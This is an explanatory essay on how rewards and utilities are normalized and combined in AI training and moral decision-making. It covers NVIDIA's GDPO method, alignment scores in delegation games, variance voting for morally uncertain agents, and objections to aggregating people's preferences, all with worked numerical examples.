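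When a model is trained on several goals, developers usually add up the rewards before rescaling them. *GDPO*, a 2026 NVIDIA paper by Liu, Dong and colleagues, shows that this loses information. Suppose the model writes two answers, each of which can earn one point for correctness and one for format, and the first earns nothing.

| Total rewards | Advantages under GRPO | Advantages under GDPO |
|---|---|---|
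| 0 and 1 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −0.71 and 0.71 |
| 0 and 2 | −0.71 and 0.71 | −1.41 and 1.41 |

GRPO produces the same signal whether the second answer achieves one goal or both. For a single question, that would be reasonable, because doubling both totals only changes the unit. But training adds up the signals from many questions, so the unit has to be the same for all of them. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so the two cases produce different signals. It then rescales the totals across the batch of questions, so that adding more goals doesn't make the signals larger.

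Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on calling software tools, mathematics and programming. The models were small, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters. These are some of the results, including scores on the AIME, a hard mathematics competition for schools:

| | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion: accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| Tool calls, 1.5 billion: correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
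| AIME, 1.5 billion: accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME, 1.5 billion: answers too long | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, 7 billion: accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME, 7 billion: answers too long | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| CodeContests, 7 billion: tests passed | 47.3% | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| CodeContests, 7 billion: code with bugs | 29.7% | 3.9% | 2.5% |

GDPO usually did better than GRPO, though GRPO was slightly more accurate in a few cases. Another proposed remedy, which skips the division by the standard deviation, produced a model that never got the format right.

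Rescaling each reward separately to the same spread treats the rewards as equally important. Suppose the model writes 16 answers, of which 8 are correct and 15 have the right format. After rescaling, being correct is worth about 1.9 and having the right format is worth 4, because the format scores vary less. A correct answer in the wrong format then gets a lower advantage than a wrong answer in the right format, although each earned one point before rescaling. These relative weights change as the model improves, without anyone having chosen the change.

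Liu and colleagues treat the goals as equally important by default, and suggest multiplying the rescaled rewards by weights to change this. In their tests, cutting the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, because keeping answers short is so much easier than getting them right. It worked better to build the priority into the reward itself, by rewarding a short answer only if it was also correct. With GDPO, this raised the larger model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, while the share of answers that were too long rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

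### Comparing an agent with the person it serves

Some uses of normalization don't need an exchange rate between people. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) studies AI agents that act for different people, such as two self-driving cars choosing routes for their passengers. It measures how closely each agent's preferences match those of the person it acts for. Neither utility function has a natural zero or unit, so the paper subtracts a constant from each and divides the result by a measure of its size. The paper proves that the rescaled functions are identical exactly when the preferences are. The alignment score is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled functions.

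If we subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation, the score depends only on the correlation ρ:

alignment = 1 − √((1 − ρ)/2).

Identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. An agent that worked for Ann but had Bob's preferences about the garden would score about 0.13, because the correlation is −0.5. Sourbut and colleagues rule out measuring distance by the largest single difference, the method that leads to equal ranges. On that measure, two utility functions could score 0 even if they disagreed only about which outcomes were best and worst.

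The score measures how much an agent and a passenger disagree, not how much is at stake for the passenger. To judge how well the passengers do as a group, the same paper averages their original utilities, which assumes that those utilities share a common unit.

### Agents that are unsure about morality

An AI agent may also have to act on several moral theories at once. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) were the first to apply variance voting (variance normalization weighted by credence) to agents that make a sequence of decisions. For each theory, the agent learns the total choice-worthiness it can expect after each action, and it rescales these totals before combining them.

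Philosophers had not said which decisions the variance should cover when an agent makes a sequence of them. Ecoffet and Lehman average it over the situations the agent meets. Those situations depend on the agent's behavior, which in turn depends on the variance. The behavior and the variance converged together in their experiments, but Ecoffet and Lehman also constructed a case in which the two never converge.

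"Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty" tested agents on simple versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit X people unless the agent diverts it towards one other person. Utilitarianism counts everyone harmed, while the deontological theory counts only harm that the agent causes. Agents using variance voting diverted the trolley more readily as X rose, and chose a compromise when one was available. A rival method gave each theory a fixed budget of votes to distribute freely across decisions. When there was only one decision, the theory with more credence always determined the outcome, however little was at stake according to that theory.

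Variance voting failed when the agent could also trigger a "doomsday" that neither theory wanted.

| | Divert, harming one | Do nothing, harming X | Doomsday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | −1 | −X | −300 |
| Deontology | −1 | 0 | −10 |

Suppose X is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, and this is the agent's only decision. When X is 10, an agent without the doomsday option diverts the trolley if its credence in utilitarianism is above 37%. With the option, the threshold is 78%. Adding doomsday raises utilitarianism's standard deviation from about 2.7 to 140, but deontology's only from 0.5 to 4.5, so saving nine lives carries little weight. Adding doomsday did not affect the budget method. Ecoffet and Lehman note that one could delete doomsday because both theories reject it, but they see no obvious way to extend this to harder cases.

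Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, let the credences vary from action to action. In their example, a firefighting robot in a hospital under blockade can save either a store of insulin in the left room or a patient in the right room. The robot can't reliably predict how many lives the insulin would save, so when it evaluates the left room, it should give less credence to a theory that depends on such predictions. Surprisingly, the robot can then choose an action that is worse according to every theory.

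| | Credence for left | Score for left | Credence for right | Score for right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First theory | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Second theory | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
| **Weighted total** | | **2.2** | | **2.61** |

Both theories prefer the left room, but the right room wins. Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a university can admit women at a higher rate than men in every department but at a lower rate overall.

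Changing the zero gives another explanation. Subtracting 3 from both of the second theory's scores makes them 1 and 0. This leaves its preferences unchanged, but the totals become 1 for the left room and 0 for the right. In ordinary expected choice-worthiness, a theory has the same credence for every action, so the constant cancels when we compare totals. Here the second theory's credence is 0.4 in one total and 0.87 in the other, so the constant does not cancel. The method therefore needs a real zero for each theory as well as a common unit. Szabo and Modgil set aside how the scores are assigned.

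Moral neutrality is a natural candidate for the zero point of a reward scale. Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, suggest reading a positive reward as good, a negative one as bad and zero as neutral. But the position of the zero doesn't always matter in ordinary training. If every task lasts ten steps, adding 2 to the reward for each step doesn't change how the agent behaves. If the agent can finish early, it may, because the total added then depends on the number of steps. For example, adding 2 turns a loss of 1 point per step into a gain of 1 point, so an agent that would have hurried will dawdle instead. Adding a constant matters in population ethics for the same reason, since the outcomes contain different numbers of people. Knoks and Slavkovik also doubt that moral reasons are just numbers that one can always add up.

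### Does adding up preferences need a moral defence?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to aligning AI with combined preferences at all. They argue that expected-utility theory doesn't determine which preferences are acceptable, and that a utility function may obscure values that a person can't trade against each other. So the theory can't show that an AI system ought to maximize a sum of people's utilities, which would take a moral argument. They propose that AI systems follow standards suited to their social roles, such as the role of a general assistant, and that the people affected negotiate and agree on those standards.

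Harsanyi's theorem can't justify weighting people by how consistent their answers are, so the objection succeeds on this point even if the theorem is offered as the moral argument. Aouad and colleagues cite it to justify average utility as their goal, but its conditions on society's preferences are themselves ethical claims, and it doesn't determine each person's weight.

Gölz and colleagues treat high average utility as a minimal requirement, not as a full account of what AI systems should do. Someone who rejects utilitarianism might still worry about a method that could do five times worse than necessary on average. But even this minimal requirement needs a common unit for different people's utilities, and a ratio such as "five times worse" also needs a zero point.

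A defender of aggregation can also say that trade-offs are unavoidable. A system that gives everyone the same answer to a disputed question will please some people more than others, whether or not its developers aggregate preferences. Negotiated standards also involve trade-offs. If Ann and Bob agree on a standard that makes her slightly worse off and him much better off, their agreement implies an exchange rate between their utilities, as the Nash bargaining solution does. But Ann has accepted that exchange rate, whereas nobody asked the people whose pooled choices trained a reward model to accept theirs. Agreement justifies an exchange rate better than a fitted β does, but for a system with millions of users, someone still has to say who negotiates and what happens if they fail to agree.

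Ecoffet and Lehman suggest making the moral judgement explicit by asking people what an agent should do when moral theories conflict, then inferring a common scale from their answers. If most people would divert the trolley to save five but not to save two, their answers limit the exchange rates between the two theories. The scale would reflect the respondents' moral views, and anyone who disagreed with it would at least know which judgement to dispute.
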